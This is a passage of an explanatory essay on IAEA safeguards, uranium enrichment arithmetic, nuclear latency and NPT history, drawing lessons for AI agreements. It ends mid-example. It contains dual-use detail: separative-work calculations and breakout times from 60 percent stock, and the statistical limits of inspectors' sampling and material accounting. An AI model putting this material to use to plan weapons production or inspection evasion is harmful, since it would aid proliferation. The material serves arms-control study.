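# Why nuclear safeguards verify non-diversion and do not prevent latency, and what this means for AI agreements

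## What safeguards check, what enrichment is, and what nuclear latency means

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programmes, mostly under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states. Every other party promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and agrees to let the IAEA check its nuclear material. Safeguards are the technical measures the IAEA uses for these checks.

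Inspectors verify that a state's nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. They do not limit how much uranium the state may enrich, to what level, or how much it may keep. A state can therefore hold uranium that is close to weapons grade, declare all of it, and pass inspection. For example, Iran's declared stock before the airstrikes of June 2025 included about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

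Iranian officials have defended that stock on legal grounds. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran: Enriching Uranium at 60% Does Not Violate NPT*, the official Kazem Gharibabadi argued that the treaty sets no limit on enrichment levels and obliges states only not to divert their programmes to weapons. He is right that there is no limit, but states have other obligations too. The treaty also forbids a state to seek help in making weapons, and its safeguards agreement obliges it to declare its material. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, agreed that enrichment "per se is not a forbidden activity", but said, in remarks reported by TRT World, that his agency could not ignore a growing stock so near to what a bomb requires. He was concerned about what Iran could soon do with its uranium, while Gharibabadi was defending what it had done so far.

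Some proposals for international AI agreements have the same gap. Inspectors would check AI development roughly as the IAEA checks uranium, but states would remain free to build up computing power that could bring them close to a dangerous capability.

### What inspectors verify

A non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The state declares its material and facilities and keeps accounts of them. Inspectors check these accounts by counting, weighing and sampling material on site, and use seals and cameras between visits.

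Inspectors look for diversion, which the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines as the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities for nuclear weapons, for other nuclear explosive devices "or for purposes unknown". Because of that last phrase, inspectors do not have to show that missing material went into a bomb. Material is declared if the state has reported it, and undeclared if the state had a duty to report it but did not.

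Under a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA tries to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the state. A state could carry out undeclared production by slipping extra uranium into an inspected reactor, leaving it there long enough to form plutonium, and then removing it. These detection aims cover what a state is doing or has done, not what it could do next year with material and machines it has honestly declared.

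Inspectors also do not judge what a state intends. IAEA analysts map the technically plausible routes by which a state could obtain material for a weapon, and use this to decide where to concentrate effort. According to the glossary, this analysis involves no judgement about whether the state means to follow any of the routes. In a booklet on the aims and limitations of safeguards, the IAEA (1983) wrote that it had "neither the authority nor the means" of evaluating states' future nuclear intentions, and that it could not physically prevent a state from breaking its agreement. It could report a breach to its members and to the United Nations Security Council, and the risk of early detection might deter a state from trying.

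The IAEA plans inspections around the significant quantity, the approximate amount of missing material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For uranium enriched to 20 percent or more, it is 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235, the amount in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. These quantities allow for manufacturing losses and are larger than the minimum mass that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. For uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, which needs further enrichment for use in a weapon, the significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235.

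### From reactor fuel to weapons-grade uranium

Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235. Only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction by itself, and most reactors and all uranium bombs need a higher share of it than natural uranium contains. Enrichment is the process of raising that share.

Ordinary power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent. Some research reactors use 20 percent, and some advanced power reactor designs work best just below that level. The IAEA's main threshold is 20 percent, with uranium below it classed as low-enriched and uranium at or above it as highly enriched. Weapon designers prefer about 90 percent or more, which is usually called weapons-grade.

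These boundaries are not sharp. A bomb made with 20 percent enriched uranium is possible in theory but would need an impractically large mass of it, while a bomb made with 60 percent uranium is quite practical. The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, cites unclassified calculations for a relatively simple weapon designed to use 93 percent uranium. Substituting the same mass of 60 percent uranium cuts the yield by a factor of about four, from 10–15 kilotons to 2.5–4. Using about four times the mass would restore the yield but make the weapon too heavy for a missile. So a state with enough 60 percent uranium already has the material for a crude bomb, and enriching it further would allow a lighter and more powerful one.

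The usual enrichment machine today is the gas centrifuge, a tube that spins uranium hexafluoride gas at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 drift toward the wall, and the gas near the axis becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine does very little enrichment, so engineers connect hundreds or thousands of them in cascades, which pass the richer gas forward to the next stage and the poorer gas back to the previous one.

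A centrifuge can enrich uranium for either fuel or weapons. Gary Samore (2022), in *How Close Is Iran to the Bomb?*, notes that cascades for low-enriched and highly enriched uranium use the same centrifuges in different layouts. Fuel production requires a much larger scale. A large power reactor consumes about 20,000 kg of uranium fuel enriched to 5 percent each year, while a single bomb takes a few tens of kilograms of weapons-grade uranium.

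### How much work each stage takes

Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). They use the same unit for the capacity of a plant, in SWU per year. The calculation starts from three streams of uranium: the feed that goes in, the enriched product that comes out, and the depleted remainder, or tails. Call their masses F, P and T, and their uranium-235 fractions x_F, x_P and x_T. No uranium disappears, so:

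F = P + T

F = P × (x_P − x_T) / (x_F − x_T)

The separative work is the value of the two output streams minus the value of the feed:

SWU = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The function V measures how thoroughly a stream is separated. It is zero for an equal mixture of two isotopes and rises as the stream approaches either pure isotope.

Suppose a state has uranium enriched to 60 percent and wants one significant quantity at 90 percent, with tails at 20 percent. The product P is 27.8 kg, and the feed F is 27.8 × (0.9 − 0.2) / (0.6 − 0.2), or about 48.6 kg, which leaves 20.8 kg of tails. V is 1.758 for the product, 0.832 for the tails and 0.081 for the feed, so the work is 48.9 + 17.3 − 3.9, or about 62 SWU. A plant with a capacity of 10,000 SWU a year can do this in a little over two days. The table gives the same calculation for other starting points.

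| Feed | Tails | Uranium feed needed | Separative work | Time at 10,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.711%) | 0.3% | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU | 196 days |
| 5% | 0.7% | 577 kg | 1,200 SWU | 44 days |
| 20% | 5% | 157 kg | 260 SWU | 10 days |
| 60% | 20% | 49 kg | 62 SWU | 2 days |

A state that starts with reactor fuel enriched to 5 percent has less than a quarter of the enrichment work left. If it starts at 20 percent, about a twentieth remains, and if it starts at 60 percent, little more than a hundredth remains.

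Most of the work of enrichment is at the low end of the scale, in the range of power reactor fuel, because that is where most of the uranium-238 is removed. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. If none of those 7 were lost, reaching 5 percent would mean removing 860 atoms of uranium-238. Going from 5 to 20 percent would mean removing 105 more, from 20 to 60 percent about 23, and from 60 to 90 percent about 4.

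The results depend on the tails assumed. A state in a hurry can leave a lot of uranium-235 in the tails, which saves work but uses more feed. The 20 percent tails in the last row are still worth keeping. Holdren assumes 93 percent product and 0.3 percent tails throughout, and finds that 71 percent of the work is complete at 5 percent enrichment and 97 percent at 60 percent. On his assumptions, the final step from 60 percent would occupy the 10,000-SWU plant for about five days instead of two, which is still a short time.

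The size of the plant changes the time required much more. Holdren estimates that one large power reactor needs 146,000 SWU a year. By the formula, a plant of that size could produce a significant quantity of weapons-grade material in about 13 days from natural uranium, or about three days from 5 percent enriched fuel. A state that built the plant only to fuel one reactor from its own uranium would still have that capacity.

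All of this can take place within a safeguards agreement. The agreement sets no enrichment level at which a state must stop, and even uranium enriched to 90 percent would not count as diversion if the state declared it and kept it in peaceful use. Samore raised this possibility for Iran in 2022. The IAEA's unit of account, the significant quantity, also does not closely track the work of enrichment. The 577 kg of 5 percent uranium in the table contains about 29 kg of uranium-235. That is less than half a significant quantity on the IAEA's scale for low-enriched uranium, but enriching it further to weapons grade would yield a full significant quantity.

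The times in the table are the main part of what analysts call breakout time, which for uranium is the time from a decision to the first significant quantity of weapons-grade material. They are lower bounds. In a similar example, the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* calculates that a plant with a capacity of 6,000 SWU a year, needing 17.7 SWU for each kilogram of 90 percent product, would produce a significant quantity in about a month. It adds that such calculations assume the centrifuges perform perfectly, which they seldom do.

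Technicians may also have to reconnect the cascades for the higher enrichment level, or run the gas through in several passes. Some uranium stays behind in pipes and filters. The product is still a gas, and a bomb needs metal. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn pure compounds of highly enriched uranium into finished metal components in one to three weeks. This assumes that the workshops exist, the staff have practised on substitute materials, and the rest of the device is built and tested. For a state starting from low-enriched uranium, the IAEA estimates 3 to 12 months.

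### Latency and hedging

A state has nuclear latency when it has the technology or material to build a nuclear weapon quickly but has not built one. Latency is a matter of degree. A state with trained engineers and a pilot centrifuge plant has some, while a state with a large plant and a stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent has much more. Hedging means deliberately maintaining latency to keep the option of building weapons later.

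The IAEA has known about the problem for decades. In its 1983 booklet, it estimated that 20 to 30 countries were technically capable of making nuclear explosives and that the number might double within decades. It then asked what difference it made if such a country kept to peaceful uses, given that a political change could lead it to cross the line "without too much loss of time". It answered that the capability would spread whatever anyone did. Embargoes had slowed the technology but not stopped it. The remaining option was to bind states by treaty and have them do their nuclear work in full view of inspectors. This answer is defensible, but it accepts latency and depends on states continuing not to want weapons.

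Latency and hedging are hard to tell apart from outside because they differ in purpose, which leaves few physical traces. Russia, for example, supplies the fuel for Iran's one power reactor, so Iran had no immediate need to enrich its own. Holdren lists three possible reasons for doing so anyway: to have a weapon option, to insure against a Russian cutoff, and to start toward fuelling future reactors. He thinks a combination is most likely. The same centrifuges would serve any of these purposes, so an inspector could measure every cylinder of gas correctly and still not know which purpose mattered most to the government.

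### Three routes to the material, and then the weapon

In a breakout, a state uses its known, inspected plants to make weapons-grade uranium as fast as it can, hoping to finish before anyone stops it. Samore thinks this is a poor choice for a state under regular inspection, because inspectors would probably notice quickly. The state would then face sanctions or an attack while it was still hiding the material and building the device.

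Sneak-out is production at secret plants. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) argued that this route is attractive because declared sites are well inspected. If Iran removed a small quantity of enriched uranium from a declared plant, the IAEA would very likely find out, whereas a hidden plant is harder to detect. On this view, the American focus on breakout time was misplaced. Samore agrees that sneak-out would be safer for Iran than breakout if it stayed secret, but he doubts that it would, because a secret plant takes years to build and foreign intelligence agencies had thoroughly penetrated Iran's nuclear establishment. His argument relies more on intelligence agencies than on inspectors, and it may not apply to a state that keeps its secrets better.

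A state could also combine the two routes. According to the Washington Institute, it could make low-enriched uranium openly and then enrich it further at a small hidden plant. Suppose the hidden plant had a capacity of 1,000 SWU a year, which by Holdren's estimate is about what 1 percent of Iran's centrifuges could provide before the 2025 strikes. It would need more than five years to produce a significant quantity of 90 percent enriched uranium from natural uranium, about 14 months from 5 percent feed, and about 23 days from 60 percent feed. The last of these is shorter than the one month that the IAEA (2026) sets as its goal for detecting diversion of that much highly enriched uranium. Taking declared material to the plant would be diversion, which inspectors would be looking for. But a legally held stock greatly reduces the size of the secret plant a state would need and the time it would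 have to stay secret.

Samore suggests that Iran was pursuing "creep out", a gradual expansion of enrichment at declared plants under IAEA monitoring. Each step is small, and the state can present it as peaceful or reversible. Safeguards are less able to obstruct this route than the other two, because a state can expand enrichment a long way without diverting any nuclear material.

After any of these routes, engineers must still build the weapon. For an implosion bomb, they must cast and machine the uranium metal and surround it with high explosive that compresses it rapidly and evenly. To put the device on a missile, they must also make it small and robust enough. Estimates of how long this takes vary widely. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) reports that US intelligence has in the past estimated about a year for Iran, and that General Mark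 Milley, then the top US military officer, said "several months" in 2023 without explaining his assumptions. Holdren says respectable estimates range from a month to a year. Samore cites an Israeli intelligence officer who thought in 2020 that it could take as long as two years, though perhaps less than a year for a test device.

The estimates vary partly because some are for a device for an underground test and others are for a missile warhead, which is much harder to make. They also depend on how much a state has prepared. The American figure assumed that Iran would enrich uranium and build the weapon in parallel, so the slower task would determine the total time. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, each task would have taken about a year. Once a state has a large stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, the remaining enrichment takes only days or weeks, and building the weapon takes up nearly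 all of the remaining time. Much of that work involves explosives and electronics but no nuclear material, so the material accounting that safeguards rely on would not detect it.

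## 1945–1972: From international ownership to checking for diversion

In 1946 the United States proposed a system that would have limited latency directly. An international authority would have owned the world's uranium and run every enrichment plant, and a government would have broken the rules just by building its own plant. Under the model agreement that the IAEA published in 1972 and still uses, governments keep their plants and inspectors check that no material has gone to weapons. Governments moved from the first approach to the second in stages, largely because too few states would accept anything stricter.

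### Why the planners of 1946 rejected inspection

The American plan came from five consultants appointed in January 1946 by a State Department committee under Dean Acheson. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, which included Robert Oppenheimer, the former director of the Los Alamos laboratory. They began by trying to design an inspection system, but after several weeks of study they concluded unanimously that inspection could not provide security while nations were free to develop atomic energy and had only promised not to use it for bombs (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). Historians usually call their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

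The consultants argued that peaceful and military programmes involve the same work for much of their course, so a treaty that banned only the bomb would depend on each government's good faith until very late in a programme. Inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon. They would also have to keep up with the science, because they would be unlikely to find a plant that used a process they didn't know. The consultants doubted that a job of policing and auditing would attract people good enough to do it.

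One estimate was that a single gaseous diffusion plant, of the type then enriching uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, would need 300 inspectors to guard against diversion. The inspectors would have to question staff of any rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone. Some of this pessimism now looks excessive, since the IAEA covers the whole world with a few hundred inspectors and has instruments that nobody had in 1946.

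But the consultants' main argument was about rivalry between nations, which better instruments do not remove. A government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start secret work of its own. Every national plant that could quickly switch to making bomb material would add to the suspicion.

They therefore wanted an Atomic Development Authority to take over the risky work. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reprinted by Atomic Archive, proposed that the authority own the world's useful uranium and thorium or control them through leases. The authority would also do its own research so that its staff could recognise new methods of making bomb material.

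The consultants used a physical test to decide what the authority should run. An activity was "dangerous" if, as built or after small changes, it solved one of three problems: getting the raw material, producing enough fissile material of the right quality, or making that material into a weapon. Uranium mining, every known method of enrichment, plutonium production and research on nuclear explosives were all dangerous by this test, so the authority would have a monopoly on them. Nations and companies could do the "safe" work of using radioactive tracers in medicine, running small research reactors and, under light supervision, generating power in reactors that burned "denatured" fuel.

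Denaturing meant mixing fissile material with another isotope, so that nobody could use it in a bomb without a difficult separation. This has proved fairly effective for uranium, which can be denatured with uranium-238, but not for plutonium, since the IAEA now treats almost every isotopic mixture of plutonium as usable in an explosive. The consultants had warned that the line between safe and dangerous would move and that the authority would have to keep re-examining it.

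International ownership was meant to give early warning. If only the international authority could lawfully mine uranium or run an enrichment plant, any other mine or plant would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. Other governments could act at the first sign of construction, without having to prove its purpose. A government might still seize an international plant on its own soil, but the seizure would be an unmistakable warning to the others.

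The consultants also wanted to permit only activities that would leave a long delay between diversion and a weapon. They estimated that a nation that diverted the fuel from one denatured power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons. Today, a state that holds enough uranium enriched to 60 percent may need only days to enrich it to weapons grade.

Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen as US representative, took a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added penalties for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto them. The Soviet Union objected to losing its veto and to foreign control over its industry. The two sides also disagreed about whether controls or disarmament should come first. Acheson's committee had left open when the United States would stop making bombs. Baruch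 proposed that the United States give up its bombs only once the controls were working, while Soviet negotiators wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed first. In December 1946 ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Soviet opposition in the Security Council then ended the plan's chances of adoption.

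### Atoms for Peace and the IAEA Statute

By December 1953 the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom had both tested nuclear weapons, and limiting the technology to a few countries looked less realistic. That month President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace". Governments would contribute uranium to an international agency, which would make it available for medicine, agriculture and electric power. In return, recipients would accept checks on how they used the uranium.

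Article II of the IAEA's Statute, in force since July 1957, instructs the agency both to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance does not serve any military purpose. According to the IAEA glossary, the Statute authorises safeguards on items that the agency supplies or supervises, and on other activities at the request of the states concerned. So in 1957 a state that built its entire nuclear programme itself and did not ask for safeguards did not have to accept agency inspections.

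The Statute did contain one rule against stockpiling. Article XII.A.5 allowed the IAEA to require a state to deposit with it any plutonium or other fissile material, recovered or produced as a by-product, beyond what the state's specified research and reactors needed. The rule applied to IAEA projects and to arrangements in which the parties had asked for safeguards. It would have limited one important kind of latency, but the IAEA has never put it into practice.

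Inspection expanded slowly. The IAEA wrote in a 1983 booklet that its Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency, approved the first safeguards system in 1961, for small reactors only. Inspectors first used it in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway. The Board extended safeguards to all reactors in 1965 and to fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants over the next three years. American officials acknowledged in the late 1960s, in a paper the State Department has since published, that the IAEA still had no detailed procedures for enrichment plants.

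### What the NPT forbids and permits

The NPT, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, extended inspection to the whole civilian nuclear programme of every non-nuclear-weapon state that joined. Four of its articles determine how close those states may come to having a bomb.

Article II contains the central promise. A non-nuclear-weapon state agrees not to receive nuclear weapons or control over them, "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, and not to seek or receive help in manufacturing them. The promise also covers other nuclear explosive devices, so a state cannot avoid it by saying a device is for peaceful uses such as excavation. The article does not mention enrichment, stocks of fissile material or the capacity to produce them.

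Article III requires the state to accept safeguards for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that it is meeting its treaty obligations, "with a view to preventing diversion of nuclear energy from peaceful uses" to explosives (reprinted in International Peace Institute, 2010). The aim is therefore to prevent diversion, but the only means the article provides is verification.

The safeguards cover all nuclear material in *peaceful* activities, and the treaty bans only explosive uses. This allows non-explosive military uses, above all submarine reactors, some of which run on highly enriched uranium. The IAEA noted in 1983 that no non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty had yet used nuclear material this way.

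Article IV protects the "inalienable right" of every party to pursue peaceful nuclear energy, from research to production, as long as the party complies with the first two articles. It also commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for these purposes. Diplomats have since argued about Article IV at length, but according to *Selected Key Documents from UK State Papers*, the negotiators gave it relatively little attention. For the British, the hardest issues were nuclear sharing within NATO, the core prohibitions and the role of IAEA safeguards.

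Article X allows a party to leave if it gives three months' notice to the other parties and to the Security Council, and describes the "extraordinary events" that have jeopardised its supreme interests. No other state has to agree that the events are extraordinary. An NPT safeguards agreement normally lasts only as long as the state remains a party, so after three months both the promise and the inspections can end while the material and the plants remain.

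In May 1968, before the treaty opened for signature, the political scientist Richard Rosecrance wrote a study for the US State Department's Policy Planning Council, which the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) summarises. He warned that a party could legally reach a state of "nuclear pregnancy", with a peaceful programme so advanced that it could assemble and detonate a bomb at short notice. Before withdrawing from the treaty, it could stockpile fissile material, test implosion techniques with ordinary explosives, experiment with fast reactor assemblies and develop nuclear propulsion for ships.

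Rosecrance thought Washington had little leverage to stop such practices. He mainly recommended maintaining American military and political commitments abroad, so that countries such as Japan and Australia would not feel they needed a bomb. The head of the council sent the study to Secretary of State Dean Rusk on 10 June 1968, two days before the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty.

The other documents in the National Security Archive collection suggest why the negotiators did not close the gap. Australia's prime minister did not want to give up the nuclear option for 25 years, the treaty's original term. Brazil's ambassador feared a "technological freeze" of the same length. Some Italian officials complained of second-class status. The members of Euratom, the European nuclear community, thought their own inspectors were good enough, and it took more than a year to settle how the IAEA's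 inspectors would work alongside them. These governments objected even though the treaty set no ceiling on enrichment. Some would probably have refused a treaty that did, and the treaty's value depended on their joining.

### Whether enrichment can count as "manufacture"

A state breaks Article II by manufacturing a weapon, but the treaty does not define "manufacture". The word could refer only to final assembly or also cover producing material intended for a bomb.

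William Foster, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the clearest official answer when he testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 10 July 1968. He also supplied a written statement that American negotiators had already used during the treaty talks. *Iran's Nuclear Program* (Kerr 2009) reprints the statement in full.

Foster declined to give a complete definition of "manufacture" because he doubted that one could cover every situation. He proposed looking at an activity's purpose. Facts showing that the activity was meant to produce a nuclear explosive would "tend to show non-compliance". Building a prototype would therefore count as manufacture, even if nobody finished a usable weapon. So would making components usable only in a nuclear explosive.

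He then listed activities that the United States would not regard as violations in themselves. These included uranium enrichment and the stockpiling of fissile material "in connection with a peaceful program", "so long as these activities were safeguarded under Article III". The list also included plutonium-fuelled power reactors, research on plutonium metal, and fast breeder reactors, which can produce more fissile material than they consume. He specified no maximum enrichment level or stockpile size.

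This American interpretation does not bind other governments, but it is good evidence that the American negotiators understood the treaty to permit enrichment under safeguards. The United States had drafted the treaty with the Soviet Union, and its negotiators gave the same answer while the text was still under discussion.

Foster's statement also gives grounds for a stricter reading. He said that enrichment had to be part of a peaceful programme as well as under safeguards, and that safeguards alone would not settle whether an activity complied. On the stricter reading, Article IV protects only programmes with a credible peaceful purpose, so a state has no right to enrich uranium to gain a weapon option, even if it declares all its uranium.

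The State Department argued similarly in 2005, in a passage that Kerr quotes, that judgements about Article II must consider all the facts, including the state's purpose. It listed signs of a weapons purpose, such as undeclared facilities, purchases through front companies, unusually heavy security, repeated and wilful safeguards violations, and a programme that makes more sense for weapons than for energy. It concluded that Iran's programme violated Article II, partly because it saw no reasonable economic justification for the programme.

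The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Actually, the NPT Doesn't Guarantee a Right to Make Nuclear Fuel* denies that inspectors can detect diversion from fuel-making plants early and reliably enough to stop a bomb, and cites the 1946 planners in support. In 2006, the Carnegie Endowment took the more moderate position that the NPT neither explicitly grants a right to possess enrichment technology nor specifically prohibits it. The treaty also doesn't oblige any state to sell such technology. New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV* argues that suppliers should withhold help that they think would encourage proliferation.

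The disagreement is over whether outsiders can establish a state's purpose. *What's Intent Got to Do With It?*, a law article on Article IV, finds very little information about what counts as a peaceful purpose, although officials have described some uses that don't qualify. *"Peaceful" Nuclear Programs*, a paper published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is more optimistic and proposes assessing motivation from factual indicators, much as one would assess capability. Kerr reports that not all experts accept apparent intentions as a basis for finding a violation.

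The stricter reading works best against a state that has hidden facilities or bought equipment under false names, because others can check these facts. It is much weaker against a state that declares everything and says it wants fuel for future reactors. Even when the argument succeeds, the NPT has no mechanism for determining that a party has violated it, as Kerr points out. The IAEA decides the narrower question of whether a state has complied with its safeguards agreement.

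### What the model agreement asks of inspectors

After the treaty entered into force in March 1970, the IAEA had to turn Article III into an agreement that each state could sign. A committee of member states negotiated the model text, INFCIRC/153. The first comprehensive safeguards agreements took effect in 1972.

The model agreement is narrower than the treaty. Article III refers to a state's obligations under the treaty, which could include its whole promise not to manufacture weapons. Paragraph 2 of INFCIRC/153 gives the IAEA the right and duty to ensure safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful activities, "for the exclusive purpose" of verifying that this material is not diverted to nuclear explosives. Inspectors therefore have little authority to look for weapons work that uses no nuclear material, such as designing a warhead on a computer, even though it may violate Article II.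 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, said in a 2005 interview quoted by Kerr that the agency had no "all-encompassing mandate to look for every computer study on weaponization".

The negotiators had practical reasons to focus on material. As the IAEA explained in its 1983 booklet, nuclear material is easier to detect and measure accurately than explosives, poison gas or bacteria, and no one can make a nuclear weapon without it. Industrial states such as West Germany and Japan also wanted to protect commercial secrets and keep inspectors from disrupting their plants. Paragraph 4 therefore requires the IAEA to avoid hampering a state's economic and technological development or unduly interfering in its peaceful nuclear activities.

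Paragraph 28 sets the technical objective as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". Both concern diversion, so neither deters a state from enriching more uranium and keeping it in declared storage. The text gave no numbers for "timely" or "significant quantities", and the IAEA and its advisers supplied them later in the 1970s.

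INFCIRC/153 does not cap enrichment levels, stock sizes or plant capacity. Under the agreement, these affect only how much inspection a state receives. Paragraph 6 directs inspectors to concentrate on material from which someone could readily make a weapon. The formulas for routine inspection measure material in "effective kilograms". For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, this is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A hundred kilograms of uranium therefore count as 0.25 effective kilograms at 5 percent enrichment and 36 at 60 percent.

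For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, paragraph 80 then sets an annual maximum:

Inspection days = 30 × √E

Here E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is larger, and an inspection day is one inspector's presence for a day. The maximum for such a plant cannot be set below 450 inspection days. The ceiling in the model agreement therefore limits the inspectors' time. A state may enrich further, but it has to admit inspectors more often.

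### What the Board can do

Inspectors may find discrepancies in the state's accounts, or the state may deny them access. They report this to the Director General, who reports to the Board of Governors. If the Board decides that some action by the state is essential and urgent for verification, paragraph 18 allows it to call on the state to take that action without delay.

Under paragraph 19, the Board may report a matter under Article XII.C of the Statute if it finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion. It does not have to prove that material went to a weapon, or even that any is missing. Before acting, the Board must consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. These requirements favour caution, but they can also give an uncooperative state more time.

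Article XII.C sets out the remedies when the Board finds a state in non-compliance, as it did with Iran in June 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Iran's Nuclear Program*, 2026). The Board calls on the state to correct the problem and reports it to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not comply within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off IAEA assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment supplied through the agency. The IAEA can also suspend the state's privileges as a member.

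These penalties have little force against a state that has built its own plants and does not need the agency's help. Only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions or order a state to stop enriching, and any of its five permanent members can veto either. Baruch had tried to remove that veto in 1946.

### How inspectors check the accounts

The state sends the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material, then reports each change, such as a delivery, a shipment or a loss. It divides its facilities into material balance areas. An area might be a whole plant or part of one, drawn so that the operator can measure all the nuclear material that enters and leaves.

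The state must also describe the design of each facility. Inspectors check on site that the plant matches the description, and they use the design to decide where to place instruments and take measurements. At a centrifuge plant they look at how the pipes connect the cascades, because changing the connections could allow the operator to enrich uranium to a higher level than declared. Kerr notes that under the original rules a state had to supply the design of a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. Construction could be well advanced by then. The design check also does not cover whether the state needs the plant.

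Inspectors then measure the material. They weigh a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride and use a detector to read the gamma rays from uranium-235, which indicate the enrichment. For greater accuracy they send small samples to a laboratory. They usually cannot measure every item, so they choose some at random. If a plant has N items, and a diverter would have to empty d of them to obtain a significant quantity, the number that inspectors must check is approximately:

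n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

where β is the chance of missing the diversion. Suppose a store has 200 cylinders with 5 kg of uranium-235 in each. A diverter who wants 25 kg must empty five of them. To keep the chance of missing all five at 10 percent, inspectors need to check about 74 cylinders. The operator does not know in advance which ones they will choose, and this is where the deterrent comes from.

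About once a year, the operator stops or slows the plant and takes a full inventory, which inspectors verify. They can then close the material balance:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the difference between the amount of material a plant should contain according to its books and the amount measured: MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE. PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed and PE is the physical inventory at the end. The part in brackets is the amount according to the books.

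MUF is almost never exactly zero, because scales and detectors have errors and some material sticks inside pipes. Inspectors therefore compare it with the error they expect. For an enrichment plant, the IAEA's benchmark is a standard error of about 0.2 percent of the material handled. For a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel and extracts plutonium, it is about 1 percent. Inspectors have a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss of about 3.3 times the standard error if they accept false alarms 5 percent of the time.

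How well this works depends on the plant. An enrichment plant that supplies one large power reactor takes in about 1,600 kg of uranium-235 a year. The standard error of its annual balance is about 3.2 kg, so the balance can reliably detect a loss of about 11 kg, well below the 75 kg significant quantity for low-enriched uranium. For a reprocessing plant that separates 1,000 kg of plutonium a year, the standard error is 10 kg, which is more than the 8 kg significant quantity. The annual balance alone would reliably detect only losses of about 33 kg or more, enough for roughly four bombs. Critics cited such figures from the 1970s onward.

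Seals and cameras help to fill the gaps between inspections. An inspector who has measured a cylinder can seal it, and an intact seal on the next visit shows that nobody has opened the cylinder. Cameras record movements in storage areas and where operators connect cylinders to the plant. The IAEA calls the result continuity of knowledge. If a seal breaks or a camera stops, inspectors have to measure the material again. Paragraph 29 of INFCIRC/153 calls accounting a measure of "fundamental importance" and treats seals and cameras as complements to it.

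### How soon inspectors must notice

An annual balance could reveal a diversion many months late. To decide how quickly inspectors should detect one, the IAEA estimated the conversion time for each kind of material, which is how long a state would need to turn it into finished metal parts for a weapon. It then set a timeliness goal for each kind.

| Material | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
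|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as pure unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

Spent fuel gets a longer period because it is intensely radioactive and a state must reprocess it before using the plutonium. Low-enriched uranium gets a year because a state must enrich it further. To meet the shorter goals, inspectors visit between annual inventories, check seals, review camera recordings and remeasure some of the material.

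For the most sensitive material, the detection goal is longer than the conversion time. A state that had prepared everything else could divert highly enriched uranium just after an inspection and finish the metal parts before the next one, even if inspectors met their goal. The goals also cover only detection and include no time for the Board to meet or for other governments to respond.

The low-enriched uranium class runs from natural uranium to uranium enriched to just under 20 percent, all with the same one-year goal. Yet a plant with a capacity of 10,000 SWU a year could turn uranium at the top of that range into enough weapons-grade material for a bomb in about ten days. Making the metal parts would bring the total to about a month.

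### A plant that makes 60 percent uranium and balances

Suppose an enrichment plant starts the year with 2,000 kg of uranium at 5 percent and receives another 500 kg. The operator feeds 1,740 kg of it into the centrifuges, which produce 90 kg at 60 percent and 1,650 kg of tails at 2 percent. The plant ships 1,000 kg of the tails to a declared store elsewhere. At the end of the year, inspectors check what remains.

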